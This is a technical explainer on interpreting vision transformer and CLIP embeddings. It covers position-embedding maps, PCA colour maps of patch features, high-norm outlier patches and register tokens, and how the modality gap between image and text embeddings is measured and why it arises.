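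The embeddings start with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the maps are strong evidence that the model learned this layout in training, but weak evidence of how much it relies on it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained versions of ViT-B/16 with different position schemes and fitted a linear classifier to five ImageNet pictures per class. The standard scheme scored 64.2 per cent, schemes with separate row and column embeddings or with relative distances scored 64.0, and a model with no position information scored 61.4. They also found that the pattern in the tiles changes with the training settings, so two models with different maps may be equally capable.

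Cosine similarity can mislead here too. It ignores length, so the map looks the same whether the position embeddings are large or tiny next to the patch embeddings they are added to. A component that all positions share also inflates every value. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, but without the shared 3 they are at right angles. Subtracting the average position embedding before drawing the map is therefore sensible.

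### Models that encode position by rotation

Many recent models have no table of position embeddings to draw. They use rotary encoding, which acts inside attention. For each patch, an attention head computes a query and a key, and the dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key determines how much information passes between them. Rotary encoding splits these vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's position. For a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$, with $R_\alpha$ standing for rotation by the angle $\alpha$,

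$$(R_{m\theta}\,q) \cdot (R_{n\theta}\,k) = q \cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

With rotary embeddings, the dot product of a query $q$ and a key $k$ depends on their positions only through the difference, $n - m$. If $q$ and $k$ are both (1, 0) and the rotation per position, $\theta$, is 10 degrees, positions 3 and 5 give cos 20°, or 0.94, as do positions 13 and 15. In images, some pairs of coordinates rotate with the row and others with the column. The designer usually sets the angles in advance, so a map of them would show the design, not what the model learned.

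The patch vectors still come to contain position information. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, trained a single attention layer to output each patch's coordinates from a fixed grid of random numbers. The layer succeeded with rotary encoding, perhaps because the slowest rotations can track distances across the whole image. It failed without position information and with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between patches. For a rotary model, one can therefore average the patch vectors at each position over many images and draw the similarity map from the averages.

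### Colouring patches by PCA

The usual recipe for colour maps comes from *DINOv2* (2023), the paper that introduced the image encoder of that name:

1. Run several images, often of the same kind of object, through the model and pool the vectors of all their patches.
2. Subtract the average of the pooled vectors and find the first principal component.
3. Divide the patches by their score on that component. One side is usually the object and the other the background.
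4. Discard the background and run PCA again on the remaining patches.
5. Rescale the first three components of this second PCA, use them as the amounts of red, green and blue, and put each colour back in its patch's place.

A common variant skips the second PCA, shows the first component in grey, and maps components two to four to red, green and blue. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses both versions. In its colour maps of horses, the legs share a colour, which suggests that the model gives similar vectors to similar parts of an object.

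Step 3 depends on the difference between object and background being the largest source of variance in the vectors, which PCA doesn't guarantee. PCA also doesn't determine which side is the object, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) chooses the side that agrees with the model's attention map. The result also depends on the threshold. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) splits the patches at the median score, which labels half of them as foreground regardless of the object's size.

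A clean colour map also doesn't show how well patch vectors can be used to locate objects. Yu and colleagues found that the maps of an ordinary ViT trained on class labels were much less structured than those of their own design, CRATE. They then ran an algorithm that finds objects from the similarities between patch vectors, and scored its boxes out of 100, counting a box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true one. The ViT scored 0.8 and CRATE 2.9, the same order as the maps suggested. A ViT trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 5.1. All three scores are very low, which would be hard to guess from colour maps with crisp outlines.

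### Why colours from separate plots cannot be compared

If a dog's head is green in one PCA plot and a cat's head is green in another, the matching colour is not evidence that the model represents them alike. Each PCA has its own average and components, and whoever makes the plot chooses the components' signs and colours. Three components allow eight combinations of signs and six assignments to red, green and blue, so the same data can produce 48 different pictures. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on DINOv2's successor, reports trying all 48 for its comparison of encoders and showing the "visually most compelling one". Choosing a picture this way is harmless for illustrating one model's features, but it makes the picture a poor basis for ranking models.

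Rescaling can also give the same patch vector different colours in different images, even when the components are the same. *SINDER* (2024) stretches each component's scores to the full range from 0 to 255 for every image. A patch that scores 2 on the first component gets the maximum red value, 255, in an image where scores run from −2 to 2, but about 128 in an image where they run from −2 to 6. As with patch filters, stretching also hides how strong each component is.

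One model's maps of different images can be compared if PCA is fitted once, on a balanced sample of patches from all the images, and every map uses the same average, components and colour scale. *vividRGB* (2026) reuses a common average and set of components in this way to compare different treatments of an image. This doesn't work for comparing two models, because their coordinates are unrelated.

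### When position looks like content

Smooth colour gradients across an image can come from position alone. To measure this, Pawlowsky and colleagues used 100 electron-microscope images of materials such as powders and fibres, which have no natural top or left. For each image, they fitted a linear model to predict a patch's coordinates from its final vector. They fitted it on about 2.5 per cent of the patches and tested it on the rest. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 or below means the model does no better than always guessing the average position. They repeated the test on images of random noise.

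| Encoder | Training | Microscope images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (Small+) | No labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (Small) | No labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder (Base) | No labels | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| CLIP (Base) | Captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| ViT (Base) | Class labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

A few coordinates of DINOv2's patch vectors depend almost entirely on position, rising steadily across the picture whatever it contains. When the researchers grouped patches by similarity, the groups divided an image of an evenly textured alloy into regions by position. They chose such examples to show the problem, and say the groupings are generally good for everyday photographs.

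DINOv3 has the highest score in the table, even though it uses rotary encoding. It applies the rotation in every layer, and the position signal in its individual coordinates grows with depth. That signal weakens in the later layers of DINOv2, which adds its position embeddings once, at the input.

The low score for CLIP suggests that position is less likely to dominate colour maps of the encoders in many multimodal models, but CLIP may still encode position. With so few patches to learn from, the test mainly detects strong signals. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict a patch's exact position from its vector in a ViT trained on class labels. Accuracy was still about 20 per cent in the deepest layers, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing among 196 positions.

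Position also distorts comparisons between images. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) took a patch from one photograph and mapped its similarity to every patch of another. With DINOv3, similarity was often high at the same position in the second photograph, whatever was there, especially in plain backgrounds. The paper found much less of this in DINOv2. That is compatible with DINOv2's score of 0.86 above, because a linear model can read position from a few vector components even if they are too weak to affect the overall similarity of two vectors.

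### Subtracting each position's average

A direct check is to remove the part of each vector that depends only on position, then plot again. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* writes the vector at position $p$ in image $x$ as

$$f_p(x) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector over all images and positions, and $\mu_p$ is the average at position $p$ over all images, minus $\mu$. The remainder, $c_p(x)$, is the vector at position $p$ minus the average of the vectors at that position over many images.

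In a simple example, two images have two patches each, and each patch has a vector with two coordinates. The first coordinate depends on the patch's position (−4 on the left, 4 on the right) and the second on its content (1 for a cat, −1 for grass).

| Patch | Vector | Average at that position | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, left: cat | (−4, 1) | (−4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Image A, right: grass | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, −1) |
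| Image B, left: grass | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Image B, right: cat | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |

The first coordinate has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1, so the first principal component of the original vectors accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. Colouring the patches by this component shows which side they are on. After the subtraction, only the difference between cat and grass remains.

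The check can also remove real content. If the cat were on the left in both images, the averages would be (−4, 1) and (4, −1), and subtracting them would leave zero for every patch, removing the cat too. Photographs have a milder form of this problem because sky tends to be at the top and the subject near the centre. The subtraction therefore rules out a fixed effect of position for any pattern that remains, but it can't show whether a pattern that disappears came from position or from content that typically appears there.

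The study computed the average vector at each position from 5,000 ImageNet photographs. After subtracting these averages from the patch vectors, it found that linear classifiers could no longer identify a patch's position in any layer. This result is almost guaranteed, because a linear classifier separates groups by their averages and the subtraction makes those equal. Position could still affect the vectors in other ways, for example by making them vary more at the centre than at the edges.

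The subtraction did change one conclusion about DINOv2. Its early and late layers seemed fairly similar in comparisons of complete vectors but much less so in comparisons of the remainders, so part of the similarity was a position signal that persisted through the network. In a PCA plot, DINOv2's averages $\mu_p$ form a slightly curved sheet that preserves the image grid in every layer, while in the ViT trained on class labels the sheet collapses almost to a line by layer 5.

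Cuttano and colleagues estimate position from an image of random noise to avoid capturing typical content. They find the 500 directions in which the noise image's patch vectors are strongest and remove these from all other vectors. In a test of matching points between photographs, such as the left ears of two dogs, this raised the share of DINOv3's matches that landed near the right place from 59.8 to 66.4 per cent, but raised DINOv2's share by only 0.3 percentage points. The improvement suggests that the removed directions mostly carried position. However, 500 is about half the directions in an encoder of this size, so a colour map drawn afterwards may lack other information too.

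### Unusually long patch vectors

In many large image encoders, a few patches have vectors about ten times as long as the rest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, showed them by drawing each patch's vector length as brightness. In the largest DINOv2 model, the bright spots are isolated and mostly in plain areas such as sky or a wall. A histogram of the lengths has two separate peaks. Most vectors are shorter than 100, and 2.37 per cent are longer than 150, the cutoff the researchers chose by eye.

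The long vectors appear around layer 15 of 40, only after about a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tend to form at patches that closely resemble their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues tested what they contain by training linear classifiers on single patch vectors:

| Task | Ordinary vector | Long vector |
|---|---|---|
| Name the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
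| Name the aircraft model in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Name the ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |

The long vectors hold less information about their own patch and more about the image as a whole. The researchers concluded that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their positions to store and process global information. At these positions, a colour map therefore reflects the whole image rather than the local content a viewer would expect, such as sky.

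These vectors can also dominate the PCA. If 2.37 per cent of the vectors are ten times as long as the others, they account for about 70 per cent of the total squared length. The first component may then separate long vectors from ordinary ones instead of object from background. Scaling every vector to length one limits this effect, but the long vectors may still point in unusual directions, so it is safer to identify them in a histogram of lengths and leave them out of the PCA. The histogram should use vectors from before the encoder's final normalisation, which can hide differences in length.

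### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to store global information by adding a few learned vectors, called registers, to the input sequence during training and discarding them at the output. The second peak disappeared from the patch histogram, and the only long vectors left were among the registers. One register was enough to clean up the maps, though the researchers used four in most experiments. The patch vectors were about as good for predicting position as the ordinary ones in a model without registers (65.8 against 66.3 per cent).

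Registers helped most with algorithms that rely on smooth patch maps. With DINOv2, they raised the success rate of one method that finds objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent on a standard set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, the rate fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent even though registers had removed the long vectors there too, so cleaner maps don't always improve results. Registers don't remove position signals either, since the DINOv2 model that scored 0.86 in the position test had registers.

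When Darcet and colleagues mapped how often each position had a long vector, they saw vertical stripes. They traced these to DINOv2's training code, which shrank the table of position embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without smoothing it first. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared, but long vectors remained more common near the image's edges, probably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

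Later work showed that existing encoders don't need retraining. *SINDER* found that limiting the strongest components of DINOv2's weight matrices reduced the number of long vectors, but too strict a limit seemed to corrupt the content of the maps. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identified the neurons that create the long vectors and edited their activity. According to *YARD* (2026), this method adds an extra token when the model runs and redirects the abnormal activity there. This lets researchers map the same encoder with and without its long vectors.

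Researchers now also compare these vectors across architectures, which requires a definition of an outlier that works for models whose vectors differ in scale. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2 per cent of each model's vectors as outliers. That rule finds outliers in every model, even one whose histogram has a single smooth peak, so the count alone can't show that a model has the problem. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector into a small number of active features, to study what the registers and long vectors in DINOv2 do. Long vectors from encoders without registers, including the original CLIP models, can pass through the projector and end up among a language model's image tokens.

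## How far apart are image and text embeddings in a contrastive model?

In CLIP's joint space, images and captions form two groups that do not overlap. The gap between them is so large that a photograph usually lies closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. CLIP still picks the right caption in most cases, because it ranks captions only against other captions.

### The 2022 plot

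Liang and colleagues made the gap widely known with a plot. They ran image–caption pairs through CLIP, used UMAP to reduce each joint-space embedding from 512 coordinates to two, and drew a line from each image to its caption. The images formed one cloud and the captions another, and the lines crossed the empty space between them. A second plot, made with a linear method closely related to PCA, showed the same two clouds.

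The width of the empty space in a UMAP plot is not a reliable measure of distance, so Liang and colleagues also measured the gap in the full embedding space. They used 5,000 pairs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The distance between the image and caption centroids was 0.82. The largest possible distance is 2, which would occur only if all images were at one point on the unit sphere and all captions were at the opposite point.

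Pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, and pairs of captions 0.51. Even the least similar pair of images among the 5,000 had a cosine similarity of 0.05, and the least similar pair of captions 0.01. The averages are far above those of random directions, so each modality fills only a small part of the space.

### How similar is a typical image to a typical caption?

These figures are enough to estimate the average similarity between the two groups. Let $\mu_x$ be the centroid of the images and $\mu_y$ the centroid of the captions. Multiplying out the squared distance between them gives

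$$\|\mu_x - \mu_y\|^2 = \|\mu_x\|^2 + \|\mu_y\|^2 - 2\,\mu_x \cdot \mu_y$$

For vectors of length one, every term on the right is an average cosine. The squared length $\|\mu_x\|^2$ is the average cosine over all pairs of images. (Strictly, it also includes each image paired with itself, but with 5,000 images this adds only about 0.0001.) The same holds for $\|\mu_y\|^2$ and the captions, while $\mu_x \cdot \mu_y$ is the average cosine over all combinations of an image and a caption, whether or not they match. Inserting the three figures gives

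$$\mu_x \cdot \mu_y = \frac{0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.15$$

A typical image and a typical caption would therefore be about 81 degrees apart, compared with about 60 degrees for two images or two captions.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures may come from different layers. The 0.82 is from the joint space, but Liang and colleagues' description of the layers suggests that they measured the 0.47 and 0.51 just before the final projection into it. A separate study, *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025), makes the result more credible. It compares each embedding's average cosine with all others of its modality to its cosine with that modality's centroid. The slopes of the fitted lines, 1.461 for images and 1.411 for captions, are approximately the reciprocals of the centroid lengths. The squared lengths in the joint space are therefore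 about 0.47 and 0.50, which again gives a cross-modal cosine of about 0.15.

The identity also implies that half the squared distance between the centroids, here 0.34, equals the average cosine within the modalities minus the average cosine between them.

### Which models have a gap?

Liang and colleagues found separate clouds in models that match text with videos (VideoCLIP), medical images (ConVIRT) and amino-acid sequences (CLASP). They also trained four small CLIP-type models on a public set of about three million web images, with joint spaces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 coordinates. The centroid distance was between 0.34 and 0.35 in all four, so the number of coordinates made almost no difference. These gaps were less than half the size of the original CLIP's.

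*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison, covering 98 contrastive models. It also reports centroid distances on COCO from 0.35 to 0.90 for a family of CLIP models whose training sets differed in size and filtering. The distance also depends on the test data. The model trained on the largest unfiltered set had a centroid distance of 0.88 on COCO and 0.96 on ImageNet, where the texts are class names in a fixed phrase. Published gap sizes are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same images and texts.

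Recent studies still find the gap in most contrastive models:

- Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, plotted 2,500 COCO pairs with PCA and UMAP. They saw separate clouds in CLIP, in SigLIP (a model from Google whose loss judges each image–text pair separately) and in LLM2CLIP, which replaces CLIP's text encoder with a large language model.
- Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, studied the gap in six models, including SigLIP 2.
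- Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found it in three sizes of CLIP and two of SigLIP.

*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the gap is an inherent feature of contrastive models. That may be too strong, because *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which trains models on Vietnamese captions, reports two distinct clusters for a SigLIP-type model but no apparent gap for a CLIP-type one, whose image and caption embeddings mix. This observation rests on a UMAP plot and would be more convincing with a measurement in the full space. Evidence on new models is also limited, since papers from 2026 mostly examine CLIP (2021) and SigLIP (2023).

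### What centroid distance misses

Centroid distance is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how widely each group spreads. Suppose two models both have a centroid distance of 0.82. In the first, items of the same modality have an average cosine similarity of 0.49, as in CLIP, so two typical images are about 1.0 apart, which is more than the gap between the modalities. In the second, the average is 0.90 and two typical images are only 0.45 apart, so the gap is nearly twice that distance. Most people would say the second model separates its modalities more strongly.

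Schrodi and colleagues make this objection and add three more. Centroid distance doesn't depend on which caption belongs to which image, a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate it, and straight-line distance is hard to interpret for points on a sphere. They propose the relative modality gap (RMG) instead:

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{pair}}}{\bar d_{\text{within}} + \bar d_{\text{pair}}}, \qquad d(u,v) = \frac{1 - \cos(u,v)}{2}$$

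Here $\bar d_{\text{pair}}$ is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two different items of the same modality, taken over images and captions together. The RMG is $\bar d_{\text{pair}}$ divided by the sum of the two averages. It is 0 if every image coincides with its caption, and 0.5 if an image is on average as far from its own caption as two different items of the same modality are from each other.

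The model trained on the largest unfiltered set scores 0.586 on COCO, so its matching pairs are about 1.4 times as far apart as random items of the same modality (0.586 ÷ 0.414).

Which model has the larger gap can depend on the measure. Another model in the same family, trained on the smallest unfiltered set, has a centroid distance of 0.73 and an RMG of 0.533. One trained on a very large filtered set has a larger centroid distance, 0.85, but practically the same RMG, 0.531.

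RMG has its own weakness, because it mixes separation with poor matching. Suppose four images sit at the compass points of a circle, with each caption opposite its image. The images and captions occupy the same four places, so the modalities are not separate and the centroid distance is 0. The RMG is still 0.6, because every caption is as far as possible from its image. This mismatch is a real defect in the model, but it isn't a gap in the sense of two separate clouds.

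### Guessing the modality with a linear classifier

The most direct way to test separation is to train a classifier to tell images from captions by their embeddings. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) fitted a linear classifier, which divides the space with a flat boundary, on 80 per cent of the embeddings and tested it on the other 20 per cent. An accuracy of 100 per cent means complete separation, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The held-out test set is essential because, in 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 513 points, even if their labels are random.

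Their results show how little a small centroid distance guarantees:

| Model | Centroid distance, as reported | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two image encoders, trained on pairs of identical images | 0.06 | 100% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with its usual loss | 0.66 | 100% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with extra terms that spread embeddings and pull pairs together | 0.08 | 73% |

The first and last models have nearly the same centroid distance, but the classifier separates the groups perfectly in one and makes many mistakes in the other. Two groups can be very close and still not overlap if each is thin in the direction that separates them.

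The distances in this table are probably squared. Fahim and colleagues' formula squares the distance, although their stated range of 0 to 2 fits the unsquared distance. If the values are squared, the unsquared distances are about 0.24 for the first model and 0.81 for the second. The second is close to the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues found for the original CLIP, but this match is only suggestive because the fine-tuned models have smaller joint spaces.

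A linear classifier's accuracy reaches 100 per cent as soon as a flat boundary can separate the two groups and stays there however far apart they move, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. It can also miss a separation that needs a curved boundary. If images lay near both poles of the sphere and captions around the equator, no flat boundary would separate them well.

Image and text embeddings can also have different distributions even when their centroids are equal. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted each modality's centroid from its embeddings, the two distributions still differed in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. Role and colleagues use the Fréchet distance, which captures some of these differences by adding a term for spread and orientation to the squared centroid distance. Its formula assumes that both groups are normally distributed, which Levi and Gilboa consider only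 a crude approximation for CLIP.

Reports of a gap should therefore include at least the centroid distance, the average cosines within each modality and for matching pairs, and the accuracy of a classifier on held-out data. The cosines are enough to calculate the RMG.

None of these numbers can be used to rank models by quality. Across their 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found at most a slight tendency for models with larger gaps to perform better, which they attribute to other factors, such as model size. Among models trained on the same data, a smaller RMG correlated with better performance in seven of ten comparisons, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

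### A few coordinates separate the modalities

The gap is concentrated in a few coordinates of the embedding. Schrodi and colleagues compared each coordinate's average value for images with its average for captions. Most coordinates had similar averages, but a few differed greatly, and two of these were enough to separate images from captions completely. The coordinates that differed greatly typically varied a lot within one modality and hardly at all in the other.

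Levi and Gilboa found the same in CLIP's ViT-B/32. A linear classifier using only coordinates 93 and 134 correctly identified the modality of every COCO embedding. They describe nine of the 512 coordinates as "tags" that mark a vector as image or text. Two coordinates were also enough in the larger ViT-L/14. A scatter plot of two such coordinates shows the separation without dimension reduction, but it shows almost nothing about what the images and captions contain.

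Sharma and Saxena looked for a single direction, which may combine many coordinates, by computing the first principal component of the pooled image and caption embeddings. In all 23 combinations of model and dataset, it accounted for between 94.4 and 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the image and caption centroids. Position along this direction separated every image from every caption. The two groups overlapped heavily along the second component, and position along random directions distinguished them no better than chance.

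It is surprising that individual coordinates matter so much, because rotating all image and text embeddings together leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, as Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*. The loss is therefore the same whether a gap lies in two coordinates or is rotated to spread across all 512, so the concentration must come from the architecture or the training procedure. Deleting the tag coordinates does not repair the model, as the results on removing the gap show.

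### Two off-centre ellipsoids

Levi and Gilboa also described the shape of each group. They used CLIP's embeddings before the model scales them to length one, because scaling flattens the original shape onto the sphere. Their analysis of COCO has four main findings:

1. Each group is a hollow shell. After they subtracted the image centroid, the remaining vectors had an average length of 7.59 with a standard deviation of only about 0.44, and none were near zero. This is common in high dimensions, where a vector's length combines hundreds of coordinates whose variations largely cancel out.
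2. The shell is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, because some coordinates vary much more than others.
3. The ellipsoid is tilted relative to the coordinate axes, because the coordinates are correlated.
4. It is far from centred on the origin. The distance from the origin to the centroid is 0.94 times the shell's typical radius for images and 1.03 times for captions.

The image and caption ellipsoids have different centres and sizes, and a flat boundary separates them. Each centre lies about one radius from the origin, which explains the high cosines within each modality. A typical image vector points about 47 degrees away from the direction of its centroid, and a typical caption vector about 45 degrees. If the ellipsoids were centred at the origin, the vectors in each would point in all directions and their average cosine would be near zero.

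No image or caption lies near the centre of its own group, so the centroid represents a typical item poorly. A two-dimensional plot can easily make items appear to lie near the centre, because a hollow shell looks filled when projected.

An item's position on the shell is related to its content. Levi and Gilboa define an item's conformity as its average cosine with all other items of its modality. Conformity correlated almost perfectly (0.9998) with cosine to the centroid, but this is mostly arithmetic, since the average of many dot products equals the dot product with the average. Images with high conformity showed common scenes, and those with low conformity showed distinctive people or objects. Distance from the centre of a cloud may therefore reflect how unusual an item is, and not only its subject.

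### How models rank captions correctly despite the gap

A small example with three coordinates shows why the gap does so little harm to caption ranking. The first coordinate marks the modality, the second stands for "cat" and the third for "dog". All vectors have length one:

- photo of a cat: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- photo of a dog: (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- caption "a cat": (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- caption "a dog": (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

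The centroid distance is 1.2, and the first coordinate alone separates the modalities perfectly. The cat photo has these similarities with the other items:

| Item | From the modality coordinate | From the content coordinates | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption "a cat" | −0.36 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Caption "a dog" | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Photo of a dog | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The modality coordinate lowers both captions' scores by the same amount, so the right caption still scores much higher than the wrong one. The contrastive loss never compares two images, so it is practically zero in this example at CLIP's temperature of 0.01. But if captions and photos are ranked together, the dog photo ranks above the right caption.

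In real models the penalty varies slightly between captions, because their positions along the gap direction differ slightly. Sharma and Saxena measured how much this affects the ranking of captions for an image, or of images for a caption. With the gap direction removed, the embeddings reproduced 83.5 per cent of the original ordering. Adding a term for each caption's deviation from the average caption along that direction raised this to 97.9 per cent. For ranking, the gap is therefore mostly a constant offset.

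Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings and sorted the features by whether they were active for images, texts or both. The features active for both carried the information that matches images to captions, while those active for only one modality accounted for the gap. A few strong single-modality features behaved like constant offsets. The training method favoured shared features, which could have biased the result, but in tests on artificial data it did not produce shared features where none existed.

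The similarities between images and texts vary less from one trained model to another than the positions of the image and text clouds do. Gupta and colleagues compared independently trained models, including versions of CLIP from different developers, and found that the embeddings lay in different places but the pattern of angles between images and texts was much the same. After they subtracted the centroids, a single rotation-like map between two models, fitted only on images, also closely aligned their text embeddings. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* that the contrastive loss can match pairs well without making the two groups as a whole coincide.

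The gap causes serious errors when images and texts are ranked together. Role and colleagues used CLIP to search a mixed collection of 2,500 COCO images and their 2,500 captions. When the query was an image, the first caption of any kind appeared at position 2,474 on average, behind nearly all the other images. When the query was a caption, the first image appeared at position 732. With SigLIP, the top result was always the same type as the query.

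Sharma and Saxena scored such mixed searches from 0 to 1 by whether the matching item of the other modality appeared near the top, and the average score was 0.0002. In ordinary searches, where all candidates belong to the other modality, the same family of models found the right item among the first few results about 85 per cent of the time. For the same reason, a similarity threshold that works for finding similar photographs will not work for captions. In the CLIP figures above, a cosine of 0.30 is well below average for two photographs but twice the average for a photograph and a caption.

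## Why do image and text embeddings separate?

The two encoders of a contrastive model initially place their embeddings in different regions of the joint space, and the contrastive loss does little to bring them together once most captions rank correctly. When captions rank incorrectly, a gap can even lower the loss by making the errors smaller. These effects do not depend on one encoder processing images and the other text. Researchers disagree about which cause matters most, partly because they have tested different models under different conditions.

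### Every random network has its own cone

The earliest explanation concerns the model before training. Liang and colleagues passed COCO photographs and captions through networks with random weights and found that the output vectors all pointed in similar directions, a pattern known as the cone effect. Pairs of photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in an untrained ResNet (a convolutional network) and 0.72 in an untrained image transformer. Pairs of captions averaged 0.67 in an untrained text transformer. Researchers studying language models had previously attributed such cones to uneven word frequencies. But random noise also produced average similarities between 0.41 and 0.999 in these networks, so uneven data can't be the only cause.

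Liang and colleagues also proved that a single random layer usually raises cosine similarity. The layer multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$, adds a random vector $b$ (the bias) and applies ReLU, written $\phi$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $W$ and $b$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d_{\text{out}}$, where $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. Take two fixed inputs $u$ and $v$, with $u$ being $r$ times as long as $v$. If

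$$\cos(u, v) < \frac{2}{r + 1/r}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - O(1/d_{\text{out}})$,

$$\cos(\phi(Wu + b),\, \phi(Wv + b)) > \cos(u, v)$$

Exceptions become rarer as the layer gets wider. When two inputs have equal length, the condition holds as long as they point in different directions. When one is twice as long as the other, it holds if their cosine similarity is below 0.8.

For example, if two inputs of length one are at right angles, multiplying them by $W$ in a very wide layer leaves them almost at right angles. Adding the same $b$ to both raises their cosine to about 0.5. ReLU then raises it to 0.61, because it moves every vector into the region where no coordinate is negative. A second such layer raises the cosine to 0.83, and a third raises it to 0.92. The theorem doesn't cover CLIP's transformers, which have a more complicated structure, so the evidence for them is experimental.

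The direction of the cone depends on the random initial weights. Liang and colleagues initialised a network 25 times, passed the same data through each version and plotted all the outputs together. Each initialisation gave a distinct cone in both PCA and UMAP plots. ResNets trained on ImageNet from different random weights also kept separate cones. A model with two encoders will therefore normally start with a gap, even if both encoders receive the same images.

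### Training from different starting gaps

Liang and colleagues tested whether the starting position alone causes the gap. If it does, a model that starts without a gap should finish training without one. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on COCO at a fixed temperature of 0.01, and for some of them they first rotated the text embeddings to lie as close as possible to the image embeddings.

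| Start | Centroid distance before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Text embeddings rotated onto image embeddings | 0.04 | 0.75 |

These figures are averages over three runs. The model whose gap started at 0.04 ended with a gap of 0.75, so training can create a large gap where there was almost none. That gap was 57 per cent as large as the other model's, so the starting position matters too. Both models had far less training data than the original CLIP, whose centroid distance is 0.82, so the exact figures may not carry over to it.

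### A gap works like a higher temperature

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, use a simplified model that makes the effect of a gap on the loss easy to calculate. They give every embedding one extra coordinate, equal to $\gamma$ for images and $-\gamma$ for captions, and shrink the other coordinates so that the length stays one. If $h_i$ and $k_j$ are the content vectors of image $i$ and caption $j$, each also of length one, then

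$$x_i \cdot y_j = (1 - \gamma^2)\, h_i \cdot k_j - \gamma^2$$

The last term is the same for every caption, so it cancels out of the contrastive loss. The factor $1 - \gamma^2$ multiplies every difference in similarity, and the loss divides these differences by the temperature $\tau$. The gap and the temperature therefore affect the loss only through the ratio $(1 - \gamma^2)/\tau$. A larger gap, like a higher temperature, spreads probability more evenly across the captions. Real embeddings fit this model only approximately.

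Less decisive choices raise the loss when the captions are ranked correctly and lower it when they are ranked wrongly. Suppose an image has only two candidate captions, whose similarities differ by 0.04 without a gap. A gap with $\gamma^2 = 0.5$ halves that difference to 0.02.

| Temperature | Caption ranked higher | Loss with gap | Loss without gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Right one | 0.127 | 0.018 |
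| 0.01 | Wrong one | 2.127 | 4.018 |
| 1 | Right one | 0.683 | 0.673 |
| 1 | Wrong one | 0.703 | 0.713 |

At a temperature of 0.01, closing the gap lowers the loss by 0.11 on a correctly ranked image but raises it by 1.89 on a wrongly ranked one. Keeping the gap therefore gives a lower average loss if more than about one image in 18 is ranked wrongly. At a temperature of 1, the two changes are nearly equal in size, so the gap helps only if more than about half the images are ranked wrongly.

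Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of six image–caption pairs on a sphere. They placed the images 15 degrees apart on the equator and moved the captions towards them from one side. Two pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other's caption than to its own. At a low temperature, the loss rose as the captions approached the images. This repulsion disappeared when they corrected the mismatched pairs and faded when they raised the temperature. In real data, mismatches come from wrong captions and captions that are hard to tell apart.

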